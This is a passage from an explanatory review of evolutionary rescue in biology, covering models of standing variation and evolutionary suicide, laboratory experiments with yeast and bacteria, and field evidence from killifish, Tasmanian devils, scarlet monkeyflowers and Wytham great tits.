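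A population may carry the variant before it is useful because mutation keeps supplying it, even if it is slightly harmful in the old environment and selection keeps removing it. If the variant reduced fitness by a fraction *c*, its average frequency would be *u*/*c*. If *c* were 1%, the population of 100,000 would have ten copies on average, and the formula would give an 89% chance of survival.

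This is much too optimistic, because the average hides large differences. At any moment, many such populations have no copies and a few have dozens. Orr and Unckless's 2008 paper allows for these differences:

$$P_{standing} = 1-\left(1+\frac{g}{c}\right)^{-2N_0u}$$

This gives 38% from standing variation alone and 49% with new mutations included. Still, that is well above the 18% from new mutations alone.

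A variant that had no effect in the old environment can become more common by chance. The next table shows values from the 2008 paper for a population of 10,000 and a mutation rate of one in a million.

| Source of the rescuing variant | *d* = 0.01, *g* = 0.02 | *d* = 0.02, *g* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| New mutation | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Already present, formerly harmful (cost 1%) | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| Already present, formerly neutral | 10.5% | 9.3% |

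Orr and Unckless ask how often a variant with no effect in the old environment would be decisive in the new one. The table's most favourable row depends on this frequency, which their theory cannot predict.

*Surviving environmental change* adds chance changes in gene frequency to Orr and Unckless's model and identifies conditions in which extinction risk rises with population size. In a very small population, chance can make a slightly harmful variant common, because selection against it is too weak to matter. In a somewhat larger population, selection keeps the variant rare, but the population is still too small for new mutations to be likely. Only much larger populations have enough mutations to make up for the variant's rarity.

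Standing variation can also disappear along with the habitat that maintains it. Baiotto and Guzman simulated populations that had adapted for 10,000 generations to a landscape of warmer and cooler places. They then destroyed two thirds of the habitat in one generation and began to warm the rest. Even with the same area of habitat left, populations persisted less often when it covered a narrow range of temperatures and when the cooler places were lost.

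### Many small changes or one large one

In the Gomulkiewicz–Holt calculation, many genes each contribute a little to the trait, while in Orr and Unckless's formula, rescue depends on a single gene. *Polygenic and monogenic adaptation drive evolutionary rescue* (Bellagio and Exposito-Alonso, 2026) compared the two cases in 47,250 simulations, using real genetic variation from the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* and between one and 1,000 genes affecting the trait. Each population started with 2,310 plants, and the optimum trait value jumped by up to seven standard deviations of the inherited part of the trait. No new mutations affected the trait, so the plants could adapt only through the variation they already had. The study recorded which populations were still alive after ten generations.

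After jumps of up to three standard deviations, populations survived more often if many genes affected the trait. Between 38% and 99% of all populations survived jumps of this size. After jumps of five to seven standard deviations, populations in which few genes affected the trait did better, though only 1% to 9% of all populations survived.

The reason is how trait values are distributed. When hundreds of genes each have a small effect, the values form a bell curve, and almost every population has plants one or two standard deviations from the mean. But only about three plants in ten million are five or more standard deviations from the mean in a given direction. When a single gene controls the trait, the values fall into a few clusters, and a rare variant can put its carriers very far from the mean. Most populations don't have a variant with an effect of the right size, but one that does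 may recover quickly. Among the populations that survived, those with a single gene were larger than those with many.

Single genes can have effects of this size. Bellagio and Exposito-Alonso reanalysed experiments in which researchers disabled one *Arabidopsis* gene, *FLC*, in 47 lines from different wild populations. The plants flowered about 60 days earlier, a shift of more than two standard deviations. Such a change might save a plant whose survival depended only on early flowering, but fitness in the wild rarely depends on one trait.

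The number of genes also affected how predictable the outcome was. With more than about 30 genes, a simple statistical model that used the size of the jump and the heritability correctly predicted the fate of 91% of populations. With fewer, these two variables did not improve the predictions, and the model predicted extinction for every population, which was correct only for the 84% that died out.

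Earlier studies disagreed about whether many genes help a population survive. Gomulkiewicz and colleagues argued that many genes weaken selection on each one and slow adaptation. Bellagio and Exposito-Alonso attribute part of that result to the assumption that all populations start with the same genetic variance in fitness, whatever the number of genes. Kardos and Luikart found that many genes improve survival, but they tested a jump of 3.2 standard deviations, close to the range where the new simulations agree with them.

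The boundaries at three and five standard deviations should not be applied to other species, because selection in these simulations was extremely strong. With the published values, a plant only 0.2 standard deviations from the optimum has a 14% chance of surviving to reproduce. Selection is far weaker in the example population, which can adapt through many genes and survive a jump of 6 phenotypic standard deviations, or 9.5 standard deviations of the inherited part of the trait. A more robust result is that when no combination of common variants comes close enough to the new optimum for survival, only a rare variant of large effect can help.

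### Slower deterioration and earlier stress

Almost none of the example population survives when the optimum jumps by 8 standard deviations. If the optimum instead moves that distance at a constant speed over 65 generations or more, the lag never exceeds 5 standard deviations and the population does not shrink.

Slow change also helps when rescue depends on a single mutation. Marrec and Bitbol (2020), in *Adapt or perish*, modelled microbes in a gradually deteriorating environment that only mutants can survive. Slower deterioration made rescue likely at smaller population sizes or lower mutation rates. Mutants that appeared later in the deterioration were more likely to take over.

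Suppose the population of 100,000 in the earlier example stays at that size for 50 generations after the mutation becomes advantageous, and only then starts to decline. About five mutants arise in that time, in addition to the one expected during the decline. If each has a 20% chance of success, the probability of rescue rises from 18% to 70%. The benefit comes from the period when the population is still large and the mutation is already useful. A slow deterioration that reduced numbers long before any mutant had an advantage would help much less.

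Milder stress beforehand can work in the same way. If the optimum jumps twice by 4 standard deviations, with 86 generations in between, the example population adapts to most of the first jump before the second and never shrinks. With only 20 generations in between, the lag after the second jump is 6.9, and the population falls to 1.4% of its size, about 300 times the share that survives a single jump of 8.

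When rescue depends on a single gene, mild stress can make the rescuing variant more common before a harsher stress arrives, provided the variant helps against both. In a population of 100,000, an increase from one carrier to 100 would make rescue almost certain.

Earlier stress can also do harm. If it has shifted the population's mean by 2 standard deviations in the wrong direction, the population must shift by 8 instead of 6 after the next jump. Earlier stress may also have reduced the population's size and genetic variation. In Bellagio and Exposito-Alonso's simulations, genetic variance and heritability fell as populations adapted, most quickly where few genes affected the trait, so the populations would have been less able to adapt to a second jump. Whether earlier stress helps therefore depends on its direction and on whether population size and genetic variation have since recovered.

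### When adaptation causes extinction

In all these cases, populations die out because they adapt too slowly, but adaptation can also cause extinction. Biologists call this evolutionary suicide, or sometimes Darwinian extinction. *Approaches to Macroevolution* describes it as the most extreme conflict between levels of selection, in which rising fitness among individuals drives their species to extinction.

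Adaptation can drive a population extinct because selection acts on relative fitness, so a variant can spread even if everyone leaves fewer offspring as a result. Suppose bacteria release an enzyme that digests their shared food. When all of them produce it, each leaves 1.3 descendants. A mutant that saves resources by not making the enzyme leaves 10% more descendants than its producing neighbours. As the mutants spread, there is less enzyme, and the average for producers falls steadily towards 0.8. The mutants still leave 10% more, so they keep spreading. Once they make up about 74% of the population, it begins to shrink. When they have taken over, each leaves 0.88 descendants, and the population dies out.

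More genetic variation or stronger selection would only speed this up. Someone who measured relative fitness would see a beneficial mutation spreading normally.

In many models of evolutionary suicide, the population goes extinct abruptly. A population with a strong Allee effect dies out below a threshold density and normally settles at a stable size above it. Evolution can bring the threshold and the stable size together, and then the stable size no longer exists. *Evolution of Site-Selection Stabilizes Population Dynamics* found a related collapse in a model where individuals' rules for choosing where to settle evolve. These rules usually made population size more stable, but when the population needed a minimum density to persist, their evolution sometimes drove it extinct.

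A species can also evolve to a point where a competitor can invade and drive it extinct. *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems* models a predator that also competes with one of its prey species. As the predator evolves a broader diet, the competitor eventually becomes able to invade. Once a few competitors arrive, the community switches abruptly to a state without the predator. According to the same paper, evolutionary suicide occurs in many kinds of ecological models, but experimenters and field biologists have paid it little attention, so no one knows how often it happens in nature.

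*Cooperation can promote rescue or lead to evolutionary suicide during environmental change* (2020) models individuals that help each other reproduce. Cooperation can keep the population dense enough to follow a moving optimum. But the benefit an individual gets from cooperating changes with density, so selection may favour a level of cooperation at which the population cannot persist.

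## Evidence that evolution has rescued populations

In the models, the size of a rescued population follows a U-shaped curve over time. But real populations fall and rise for many reasons, so the curve alone is weak evidence of rescue. *Evolutionary rescue during extreme drought*, a 2024 preprint by Anstett, Anstett and colleagues, sets a stricter standard for wild populations. The environmental change must have caused the decline, the population must have evolved rapidly while it was declining, and this evolution must have caused the recovery.

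### What makes rescue hard to prove

Suppose a biologist finds, years after a lake turned salty, that its water fleas tolerate salt better than fleas elsewhere. Without earlier counts, she can't tell whether their numbers ever fell. Even if she has counts, and DNA from before and after the change, she still has to rule out genetic drift, the random change in gene frequencies that is strongest in small populations. A shrinking population will change genetically even without selection. And if the fleas recovered in a rainy year, the rain may have caused the recovery rather than evolution.

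Tolerant fleas may spread but still leave too few offspring to replace themselves, as Bell (2017) stresses in *Evolutionary Rescue*. Proving rescue therefore requires evidence about absolute fitness as well as which variants spread.

The hardest part of showing that evolution rescued a population is showing what would have happened without it. In a laboratory, researchers can expose the original strain to the new conditions, see whether it dies out, and repeat the test hundreds of times. Even so, many evolution experiments don't test for rescue. *Evolutionary rescue: linking theory for conservation and medicine* notes that few put the original strain in conditions where it should decline and then allow the population to go extinct.

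### Yeast in lethal salt

Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez met both conditions in 2009, in the first experiment designed to test the theory of evolutionary rescue. They exposed hundreds of populations of baker's yeast, of different sizes, to concentrations of salt that normally kill it. Some populations died out, while others shrank and then recovered along the predicted U-shaped curve, in some cases within 25 generations, or a matter of days. Rescue required a minimum starting size, because a small population was unlikely to contain a resistant cell and could easily lose any it had by chance.

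In 2011 they raised the salt concentration at three different speeds and grouped the yeast into metapopulations, sets of local populations that can exchange individuals. In some metapopulations the local populations were isolated, in some they exchanged cells only with their neighbours, and in the rest cells could move anywhere. A robot ran day and night for several months to follow more than 2,000 populations, according to McGill University, where both men worked.

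In Bell and Gonzalez's experiment, yeast adapted best when salt rose gradually and cells moved only between neighbouring populations. When they then raised the salt abruptly, the number of populations that survived depended on how fast the salt had risen before and how much the populations had exchanged cells. Adaptation was surprisingly common in small populations at the edge of the range.

Bell's review suggests that movement between neighbouring sites would help because a cell that tolerates one level of salt usually tolerates a slightly higher level too. Moderately salty sites can therefore supply partly adapted immigrants to saltier ones. But if large numbers of cells move among all the sites, the few well-adapted cells at a site may all leave before they can multiply there.

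In a third experiment, published in 2013, Gonzalez and Bell tested whether earlier stress prepares a population for worse stress. They kept hundreds of populations of two yeast species at various nonlethal salt levels for about a hundred generations. Then they moved them all to 150 grams of salt per litre, which is more than four times as salty as seawater and was lethal to their ancestors. Baker's yeast survived more often if it had lived in saltier conditions before, but its close relative *Saccharomyces paradoxus* survived less often. Earlier exposure to the same kind of stress can therefore help or harm a population, and probably no one could have predicted which it would do for either species.

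### Population size and genetic diversity

Experiments on other organisms have confirmed that large populations survive more often. In *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient*, researchers treated bacteria with the antibiotic streptomycin in containers of 0.2 or 1.5 millilitres. After 86 hours, 3 of the 47 small populations were alive, compared with 25 of the 48 large ones. Survival hardly differed among the four doses.

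If every bacterium has the same small chance *c* of founding a resistant line, a population of *N* bacteria has a probability of rescue of 1 − *e*^(−*cN*). Of the small populations, 6.4% survived, which gives *cN* = 0.066. At the same density, the large containers hold 7.5 times as many bacteria, so 39% of the large populations should survive, compared with the 52% that did. Only three small populations survived, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and the result fits the simplest version of the theory quite well.

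Yeast and bacteria have far larger populations than most animals that conservationists worry about. *Population demographic history and evolutionary rescue* tested red flour beetles, which reproduce sexually, in 96 populations of 100 individuals. Sixty had earlier passed through a bottleneck, a period of very low numbers that removes genetic variation. The researchers moved all the beetles to a poor diet of 97% corn flour for six generations. More than a fifth of the bottlenecked populations died out, but none of the others did. Starting size cannot explain the difference, because it was the same for every population.

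Uecker, Osmond and colleagues conclude in *Modeling evolutionary rescue* that experiments and theory broadly agree, although few studies connect them closely. The agreement is mostly on the direction of effects, with larger populations, more variation and slower change all making rescue more likely. An experiment can confirm these effects without showing that the formulas give the right numbers.

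### The speed of change: *E. coli* under an antibiotic

The most direct test of how the speed of environmental change affects rescue is *Evolutionary rescue from extinction is contingent on a lower rate of environmental change*, which Haley Lindsey, Jenna Gallie and two colleagues published in 2013. They grew hundreds of populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* and raised the concentration of the antibiotic rifampicin to the same final level, suddenly in some populations and more gradually in others. More populations survived when the concentration rose slowly.

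One reason is that slow change leaves more bacteria alive for longer, so more mutations occur. Lindsey and colleagues found a second reason by examining the survivors' mutations. Some bacteria from the slower treatments carried a combination of mutations that let them resist the highest concentration. The researchers then engineered strains with every combination of these mutations and measured how well each grew at different concentrations.

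Some of the mutations gave enough protection at moderate concentrations but too little at high ones. When the concentration rose gradually, a bacterium with one of these mutations could multiply, and its descendants could then acquire another that protected them at the highest concentration. When it rose suddenly, bacteria with only the first mutation died before this could happen. In the University of Washington's *Mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013), Benjamin Kerr, who led the laboratory, explains that only single mutations could save populations facing a sudden increase.

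The intermediate step makes the double mutant much more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two mutations occurs once in a hundred million cell divisions. Both would then occur in the same division once in 10¹⁶ divisions, so a population of a hundred million would almost never produce the double mutant in one step. But if the first mutation spreads to the whole population, about one cell per generation will acquire the second.

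In the basic moving-optimum model, the speed of environmental change affects only how far the population falls behind. In the *E. coli* experiment, speed also determined which genetic solutions the bacteria could reach. A species might therefore fail to survive a fast change even though it could evolve a well-adapted form through a series of steps.

The experiment did not measure a critical rate in the sense of the moving-optimum model, because the antibiotic concentration eventually stopped rising. The bacteria were also asexual, so both mutations had to arise in the same lineage. In a sexual population, offspring could inherit one mutation from each parent, although the first mutation would still have to persist until it could be combined with the second.

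### Resistance to pesticides and antibiotics

People have, in effect, run the same experiment on a huge scale outside the laboratory. Bell writes that a new one starts whenever a patient takes an antibiotic or a farmer sprays a field. Madgwick and colleagues describe pesticide resistance as a special case of rescue with a simple genetic basis. Pesticides usually kill more than half of the pests in a field, few or no pests are resistant beforehand, and resistance comes from one or a few genes with large effects.

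Decline and genetic change are therefore easy to show, but the evidence that genetic change caused the recovery is weaker. Resistant insects in a sprayed field may descend from survivors there, or they may have flown in from neighboring fields, in which case immigration restored the numbers. It's also often unclear whether the pests would have died out without resistance. If the pesticide would only have reduced their numbers, resistance helped the population recover but didn't save it from extinction.

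Bell summarises a meta-analysis of 24 studies of antibiotic resistance in primary care patients. Bacteria from the urinary and respiratory tracts were more often resistant if the patient had recently taken an antibiotic, and the effect could last up to a year. Longer or repeated courses made resistance more likely. Bell calls this "powerful, if sobering" evidence of evolutionary rescue in microbes.

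Comparing treated and untreated patients provides good evidence that resistance spreads under treatment, but it doesn't show how many bacteria a patient had before, during and after the treatment. Bell also discusses the possibility that the drug immediately kills all the susceptible bacteria, and a few resistant ones already present multiply in the space left behind. He regards this as an ecological expansion rather than evolution by natural selection. By the definition used for standing variation, it could still count as rescue if the resistant bacteria belonged to the original population, but not if they arrived later from another person.

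Chevin and Bridle point out that biologists have generally inferred rescue from pesticides, antibiotics and pollution after it happened. This is a minor weakness for pests and microbes, because biologists can reproduce the whole process in laboratory experiments. But they can't easily repeat a river's pollution history or the spread of a disease through a wild mammal.

### Killifish and Tasmanian devils

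Gulf killifish are small fish that live along the Gulf of Mexico, including in heavily polluted Texas waters. In *Adaptive introgression enables evolutionary rescue from extreme environmental pollution* (2019), Oziolor and colleagues found that fish from more polluted places tolerated the toxic chemicals better. The parts of the genome with the strongest signs of recent selection contained genes for the molecular pathway through which these chemicals do much of their damage.

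Two of these parts came from another species, the Atlantic killifish, only 18 to 34 generations earlier. Killifish do not travel far, so people probably brought the Atlantic fish to the Gulf, perhaps by accident. One of the imported variants lacks part of a receptor gene and gives its carriers a very large advantage in polluted water.

This is convincing evidence of rapid adaptation, and the advantage is so large that the pollution may well have threatened the population. But the evidence consists of the genomes and pollution tolerance of fish living there today. It does not include counts over time showing that the killifish declined as the pollution increased and recovered as the imported variants spread.

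A contagious facial cancer, which Tasmanian devils pass on when they bite each other, reduced the species by more than 80% in under 20 years. The disease kills nearly every animal that catches it, and epidemiological models had predicted extinction. Yet populations survived in places where the disease had long been present.

*Rapid evolutionary response to a transmissible cancer in Tasmanian devils* (Epstein et al., 2016) compared devil DNA from before and after the disease arrived in three separate populations. In all three, variants in the same two regions of the genome had changed in frequency. Some genes in these regions have roles in immunity or cancer risk in humans. Drift is unlikely to produce the same changes in three places, so selection is the better explanation.

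The devils have not had a recovery that biologists can attribute to these changes. Surviving at low numbers is not the same as recovering, and it could have other causes. When devils are scarce, for instance, they bite each other less often, so the cancer spreads more slowly. The cancer itself could also evolve.

| Case | Decline caused by the environment | Genetic change during the decline | Recovery caused by that change |
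|---|---|---|---|
| Pesticide resistance | Clear, but not always a threat to survival | Clear, often in a single gene | Usually an inference, since immigrants may contribute |
| Gulf killifish | No counts that show it | Strong evidence of recent selection, but no samples from during the decline | No counts that show it |
| Tasmanian devils | Clear, over 80% | The same changes in three populations | Missing |

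Anstett and colleagues also object that all of these cases involve extremely strong selection by a single new cause of death. Climate change alters temperature, rainfall and their timing all at once, and bad years alternate with good ones. Even conclusive proof that evolution rescued a population from a poison would therefore not show that it can rescue a plant from a warmer, drier and more erratic climate.

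### The scarlet monkeyflower

The scarlet monkeyflower (*Mimulus cardinalis*) is a perennial herb that grows along streams from Baja California to southern Oregon. From 2012 to 2015, California had its most extreme four-year drought in more than 10,000 years. Amy Angert's group at the University of British Columbia had started monitoring monkeyflowers in 2010 and had stored leaves and seeds, so its counts and genetic samples cover the period before the drought as well as the drought itself.

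The study appeared in *Science* in March 2026. UBC's *Wild plants can rapidly evolve to rescue themselves from climate change* (2026) calls it the first case of evolutionary rescue in the wild in a subheading, but makes a narrower claim in the text below: researchers had shown for the first time that wild plants can evolve fast enough to recover from extreme drought. The 2024 preprint details how Anstett and colleagues tested each of the three requirements.

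To show the decline, they recorded plant survival, growth, reproduction and new seedlings in 19 populations each year. A statistical model combined these records into a yearly growth rate, where 1 means the population stays the same size. The model projected that 15 of the 19 populations would decline during the drought. Populations whose winters were driest relative to their usual climate had the lowest growth rates, which suggests that the drought caused the decline.

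To look for genetic change, they first identified variants that might matter in a drought. They sequenced the genomes of 347 plants collected from 55 populations before the drought and found about 2.2 million positions where a single DNA letter varied. At 605 of these, the variant a population carried was strongly associated with its historical climate. For 374 of the 605, the association was clear enough to tell which variant was typical of hot, dry places.

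Then they followed the 374 variants through yearly samples from 11 populations between 2010 and 2016. For each variant, they calculated a slope that is positive if the hot-and-dry version became more common. They used the median slope in each population to summarise its evolution. On the scale these models normally use, a slope of 0.1 would mean that the hot-and-dry version rose from 50% to about 65% over six years, and a slope of 0.5 would mean that it rose to about 95%.

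From 2015 to 2018, after the drought, 14 of the 19 populations had an average growth rate above 1. Populations that had shifted more strongly towards the hot-and-dry variants grew faster. The strength of this shift, measured by the median slope, accounted for 46% of the differences in growth rate (R² = 0.46, P = 0.019).

### How strong the monkeyflower evidence is

Much depends on how many populations contributed to each step. Courthouse News' *Some of California’s wildflowers are evolving rapidly to survive* (2026) describes the monitoring of 55 populations, but the number behind the central result is much smaller:

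| Evidence | Populations |
|---|---|
| Genomes from before the drought | 55 |
| Yearly growth rates | 19 |
| Genetic change followed through the drought | 11 |
| Both genetic change and growth after the drought | 10 |
| Overall shift towards hot-and-dry variants greater than drift would explain | 3 |

With ten populations, the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for a correlation of this size runs from about 0.1 (almost no relationship) to about 0.9 (a nearly perfect one). Anstett and colleagues report that two outliers do not affect the result.

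They estimated drift by making the same calculation for randomly chosen variants with no link to climate. Only three of the 11 populations had a median slope clearly above this background. All three were in or near the areas where the drought was consistently severe and selection should have been strongest, which is evidence for adaptation. But at least two populations must have grown after the drought without an overall shift that exceeded drift.

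In four of the seven central and northern populations, the median slope was negative, meaning that variants typical of hot, dry places became rarer during the drought. Anstett and colleagues suggest that these variants might help plants escape drought by flowering quickly, while selection in the north might instead favour conserving water or tolerating dryness. This is plausible, but it makes the main result harder to interpret. If the northern plants were adapting differently, a negative slope does not mean that they evolved less, and the comparison across all ten populations is partly between different kinds of adaptation.

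Anstett and colleagues also tested whether populations recovered better if they had started with more diversity in the climate-linked variants. Across 16 populations the relationship was weak (R² = 0.12, P = 0.093). After they removed three outliers, it was much stronger (R² = 0.82, P < 0.0001).

The researchers had a biological reason to treat these three populations as unusual, because an exceptional number of new seedlings had raised their growth rates. But a burst of seedlings can also be a sign of recovery. Without the three outliers, the analysis explains the moderate recoveries very well but omits some of the largest. The weak result for all 16 populations is therefore safer to rely on. Genome-wide diversity had no relationship with recovery, with or without the outliers, which suggests that any genetic effect came from particular variants.

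Three of the 19 populations remained extinct within the areas that the researchers monitored, so any rescue was far from universal. These three would be the most useful populations for testing whether evolution made the difference between survival and extinction, but a test with so few extinctions would have little statistical power. The main result concerns how fast populations grew after the drought, and a population that grows slowly may still survive.

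### Did the plants recover because the drought ended?

Anstett and colleagues tested the most serious rival explanation, that the populations recovered because the rain came back. If so, populations with wetter and cooler conditions after the drought should have grown faster, but the researchers found no such relationship among the 19 populations. They also found that the populations with the lowest growth rates during the drought did not grow fastest afterwards, as they might have if the surviving plants had benefited from having more room.

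These tests concern differences between populations, so they cannot show how the populations would have done if the drought had continued, or whether they would have recovered without evolving. The end of the drought helped every population. This could produce a recovery everywhere without explaining why some populations recovered faster. Chevin and Bridle name stress that eases by itself as one reason why rescue is so hard to demonstrate in nature.

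A population's biology could also affect both measurements. Where many seedlings establish each year, generations turn over faster, so gene frequencies can change faster. Such a population can also grow faster after a drought, even if the new variants do little to help it. The weather tests would not detect this. Planting pre-drought and post-drought seeds side by side in the field would test more directly whether evolution improved survival. If it did, plants from the post-drought seeds should do better.

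*Evolutionary responses to historic drought across the range of scarlet monkeyflower* (2025) compared ancestors grown from 2010 seed lines with descendants grown from 2017 lines. The researchers planted six populations from the north, centre and south of the range in three outdoor gardens and measured leaf traits, survival and reproduction. Differences between ancestors and descendants were few and small, and the traits had fairly low heritability.

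In an earlier comparison, *A resurrection study reveals limited evolution of phenology*, Vtipil and Sheth (2020) found that flowering had not become earlier, although plants commonly escape drought by flowering early. Researchers working in greenhouses have found more evolution. In *Regional differences in rapid evolution during severe drought*, Anstett, Branch and Angert (2021) measured five drought-related traits in 11 populations and found that the traits evolved differently between regions. According to UBC, descendants from the fastest-evolving populations lost less water through their leaves while taking in carbon.

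The garden results don't refute the genetic ones. Varied outdoor conditions can hide genetic differences visible in a greenhouse, and an advantage in severe drought might not appear in a milder year. It is also possible that few of the six populations evolved much. Still, if evolution had saved populations that would otherwise have died out, their descendants would probably show clearer improvements.

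The monkeyflower study provides good evidence that the drought caused declines, reasonable evidence that a few southern populations adapted, and suggestive evidence that adaptation sped up recovery. It comes closer to the full standard of proof than the killifish or devil studies because it has counts and genetic samples from the same populations over time. The claim that evolution prevented extinction remains unproven. The published paper's title, *Rapid evolution predicts demographic recovery after extreme drought*, makes a weaker claim than the preprint's title.

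The preprint suggests that surviving populations might cope better with the next drought, citing laboratory work on microbial communities. But in Gonzalez and Bell's 2013 experiment on yeast, earlier stress helped one species and harmed the other. Anstett and colleagues themselves warn that southern monkeyflowers may be close to their physiological limits and that selection may have used up variation they will need. Angert also doubts that long-lived trees such as Douglas fir could respond as monkeyflowers did.

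### Replicated populations outdoors

Researchers can overcome the small number of natural populations by planting many similar ones. For *Rapid adaptation and extinction in synchronized outdoor evolution experiments of Arabidopsis*, Wu, Bellagio and colleagues (2026) planted replicate populations of the small annual plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* outdoors in different climates and followed their evolution and survival over several years.

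Natural populations differ in their history, size and surroundings, so a link between evolution and recovery may have many causes. Replicates at the same site start with the same genetic variation and experience the same weather. If the same variants spread in most of them, drift is unlikely to be the cause. Wu and colleagues found that, at warm sites, early and repeatable evolutionary changes helped to explain which populations were still alive years later.

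This result is about survival, which the monkeyflower study could not test well, and the plants faced real weather instead of a single poison. But the researchers chose the founding plants and moved them to their new climates, so the populations faced an abrupt change with variation that a natural population might not have had.

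## How fast wild populations change compared with the rates they can sustain

Few field studies have the population counts and genetic samples needed to test for evolutionary rescue. Many more have recorded a trait every year for decades, and biologists can compare how fast the trait changed with an estimate of the critical rate.

To express a trait's rate of change in standard deviations per generation, researchers fit a line through its yearly means, divide the slope by the trait's standard deviation and multiply by the generation time. The advance in great tit laying dates that López-Idiáquez and colleagues found at Wytham comes to 0.052 within-year standard deviations a year, or 0.09 per generation, compared with a critical rate of about 0.05 without plasticity. The birds therefore seem to be changing almost twice as fast as they can sustain, yet there are more of them in the wood than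 a few decades ago.

This is possible because most of the change is plastic, and the limit of 0.05 applies only to genetic change. The 2014 review *Climate change and timing of avian breeding and migration* concluded that no study had yet found direct evidence of a genetic response to climate change in birds' timing. Biologists who compare a bird's trend with a genetic limit are therefore asking the hypothetical question of whether evolution alone could have produced the trend without the population shrinking.

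The answer can also depend on which standard deviation researchers use. Pagel and colleagues report a trend of 0.021 standard deviations a year for laying dates at Wytham, less than half the 0.052 given above. They probably used a larger standard deviation, such as one that pools the dates from all years and so includes the differences between early and late springs. The limit of 0.05 per generation falls between the two values, so whether the birds exceed it depends on which value is used. The choice matters because the trend and the limit often come from different studies, which may use different standard deviations.

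### Why short studies find faster change

Pagel and colleagues used data from *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* (Radchuk, Reed and colleagues, 2019) to calculate trends in laying dates, arrival dates and similar traits for 37 populations, nearly all of them birds. Biologists had followed these populations for a median of 29 years. In 25 of them, the events had moved earlier, at a median rate of 0.022 standard deviations a year. With generation times of two to four years, that is 0.044 to 0.088 standard deviations per generation.

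The fastest-changing population was one of Eurasian scops owls, at about 0.11 a year, but that study lasted only seven years. Longer studies generally found slower change, and Pagel and colleagues' fitted curve levels off at around 0.01 a year. They find the same pattern in an older collection of 31 populations, where the median rate was 0.055 per generation overall but 0.0185 in the 12 populations that biologists had followed for more than 20 generations.

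They suggest that the populations with short records may still have reserves of genetic variation, which would run down later. But those reserves depend on how long a population has been under selection, which the length of its record doesn't measure. The owls' record starts when biologists began to note their breeding dates, not when the owls began to experience climate change.

Chance is a simpler explanation. If a population's mean laying date has no trend but varies from year to year with a standard deviation of one unit, a line fitted through seven years of data will typically slope up or down by about 0.19 units a year. The typical slope falls to 0.022 over 29 years and to less than 0.01 over 60. If the owls' dates vary this much, chance could easily produce their apparent rate of 0.11.

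The median of 0.022 also leaves out the 12 populations that did not advance. Pagel and colleagues argue that trends in a consistent direction avoid the usual problem with short records. However, selecting only the populations that advanced keeps the errors that exaggerate an advance and discards many that hide one. The published quartiles imply that the median for all 37 populations is only about 0.008 a year, or 0.016 to 0.032 per generation.

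Some of the advance is certainly real. Radchuk and colleagues combined the studies that also measured selection and found that temperatures rose by 0.040°C a year, while breeding, migration and similar events moved earlier by 0.26 standard deviations per degree. Multiplying the two gives an advance due to warming of about 0.01 standard deviations a year, close to the value at which Pagel and colleagues' curve levels off. This figure is not strictly in haldanes either, because Radchuk and colleagues scaled each trait by the standard deviation of its yearly means, which can differ from the standard deviation among individuals.

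### Where the 2–4% limit comes from

Pagel and colleagues based their limit of 2–4% of a standard deviation per generation mainly on 120,000 simulated populations, each with 1,000 individuals and a single trait. For each population, they drew the trait's variance, its heritability and the supply of new mutations from distributions based on published measurements. They drew how fast the optimum moved and the width of the fitness curve from ranges they chose themselves.

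The optimum stayed still for 10,000 generations and then moved at a constant speed until the population died out or another 240,000 generations had passed. Sixteen populations died out before the optimum began to move. Of the remaining 119,984, 5.1% survived to the end, and the median population lasted 141 generations. When Pagel and colleagues counted a population as extinct once half its members died in a single generation, the median fell to 47 generations.

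These survival times mostly reflect how fast the simulated environments changed. The trait's standard deviation was typically about 0.15 units, and the speed of the optimum was spread evenly between 0 and 0.3 units per generation. In a typical simulation, the optimum moved about one standard deviation per generation, roughly eleven times as fast as the caterpillar peak at Wytham. Only about one optimum in twenty moved more slowly than 0.1 standard deviations per generation and, unsurprisingly, about one population in twenty survived.

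A rough calculation that ignores evolution comes close to the median survival time in the simulations. For a population with a fitness curve 5 units wide, the middle of the range, and an optimum that moves 0.15 units per generation, the optimum would be 18.6 units away after 124 generations if the population's mean stayed fixed. The chance of surviving selection would then be one in a thousand, which would leave about one survivor in a population of 1,000. The simulated populations could evolve, yet their median survival time was only 141 generations, so most of them failed to keep up with the optimum.

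The figure of 2–4% comes from the populations that survived, so it depends less on how many fast-changing environments the simulations included. Their optimum moved at a median of 3.1% of a standard deviation per generation. These populations also had about twice the usual supply of new mutations, and Pagel and colleagues got 1.9% after correcting for this. The formula for the critical rate gave a median of 2.2% for the same populations.

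The agreement between the last two numbers is weaker support than it seems. The survivors' median speed was 3.1%, above their median limit of 2.2%. This could not happen if the formula were right, because no survivor's optimum could then have moved faster than that survivor's critical rate. One reason is that their formula is missing a 2, and restoring it raises the median limit to 3.1%. Each population also experienced only one speed, so a survivor at 3% might have survived at 5%. A quarter of the survivors tracked an optimum that moved at more than 6.6%.

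The typical fitness curve in the simulations is also much wider than at Wytham, about 33 times the trait's standard deviation compared with about twice. Other things being equal, such weak selection lowers the critical rate. Pagel and colleagues chose the range so that directional selection would be about as strong as in field studies, but a large lag on a wide curve can produce the same selection gradient as a small lag on a narrow one.

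Other simplifications make the limit too high. The simulations brought every population back to 1,000 individuals each generation, however many had died. The optimum moved without random fluctuations, and no second trait constrained adaptation. For genetic change alone, a limit of a few per cent is still plausible. The Wytham measurements give 5%, or 2.5% if selection acts only on females, and a separate analysis of Schneider's toad gives 3.7%.

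Pagel and colleagues also propose comparing trends observed in the wild with this figure, with rates above 2–4% a possible cause for concern. This use of the figure is harder to justify because their simulations leave out plasticity, which lets the Wytham tits exceed the limit without declining.

### Estimating the lag from selection

A trend shows how fast a population is changing, but the population's survival depends on how far it lags behind the optimum, and biologists seldom know where the optimum is. At Wytham, the timing of the caterpillars provides an independent estimate of it. For most species, biologists have to infer the lag from selection. If the earliest breeders raise more young than the others year after year, the population as a whole probably breeds too late.

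Radchuk and colleagues searched 10,090 abstracts for studies with yearly records of climate, a trait and the selection on it. They found 71 suitable data sets from 17 species in 13 countries, 95% of them on birds. Body size and shape showed no consistent change with temperature. But breeding and similar events happened earlier in warm years, and individuals that were one standard deviation earlier than average had about 16% higher fitness.

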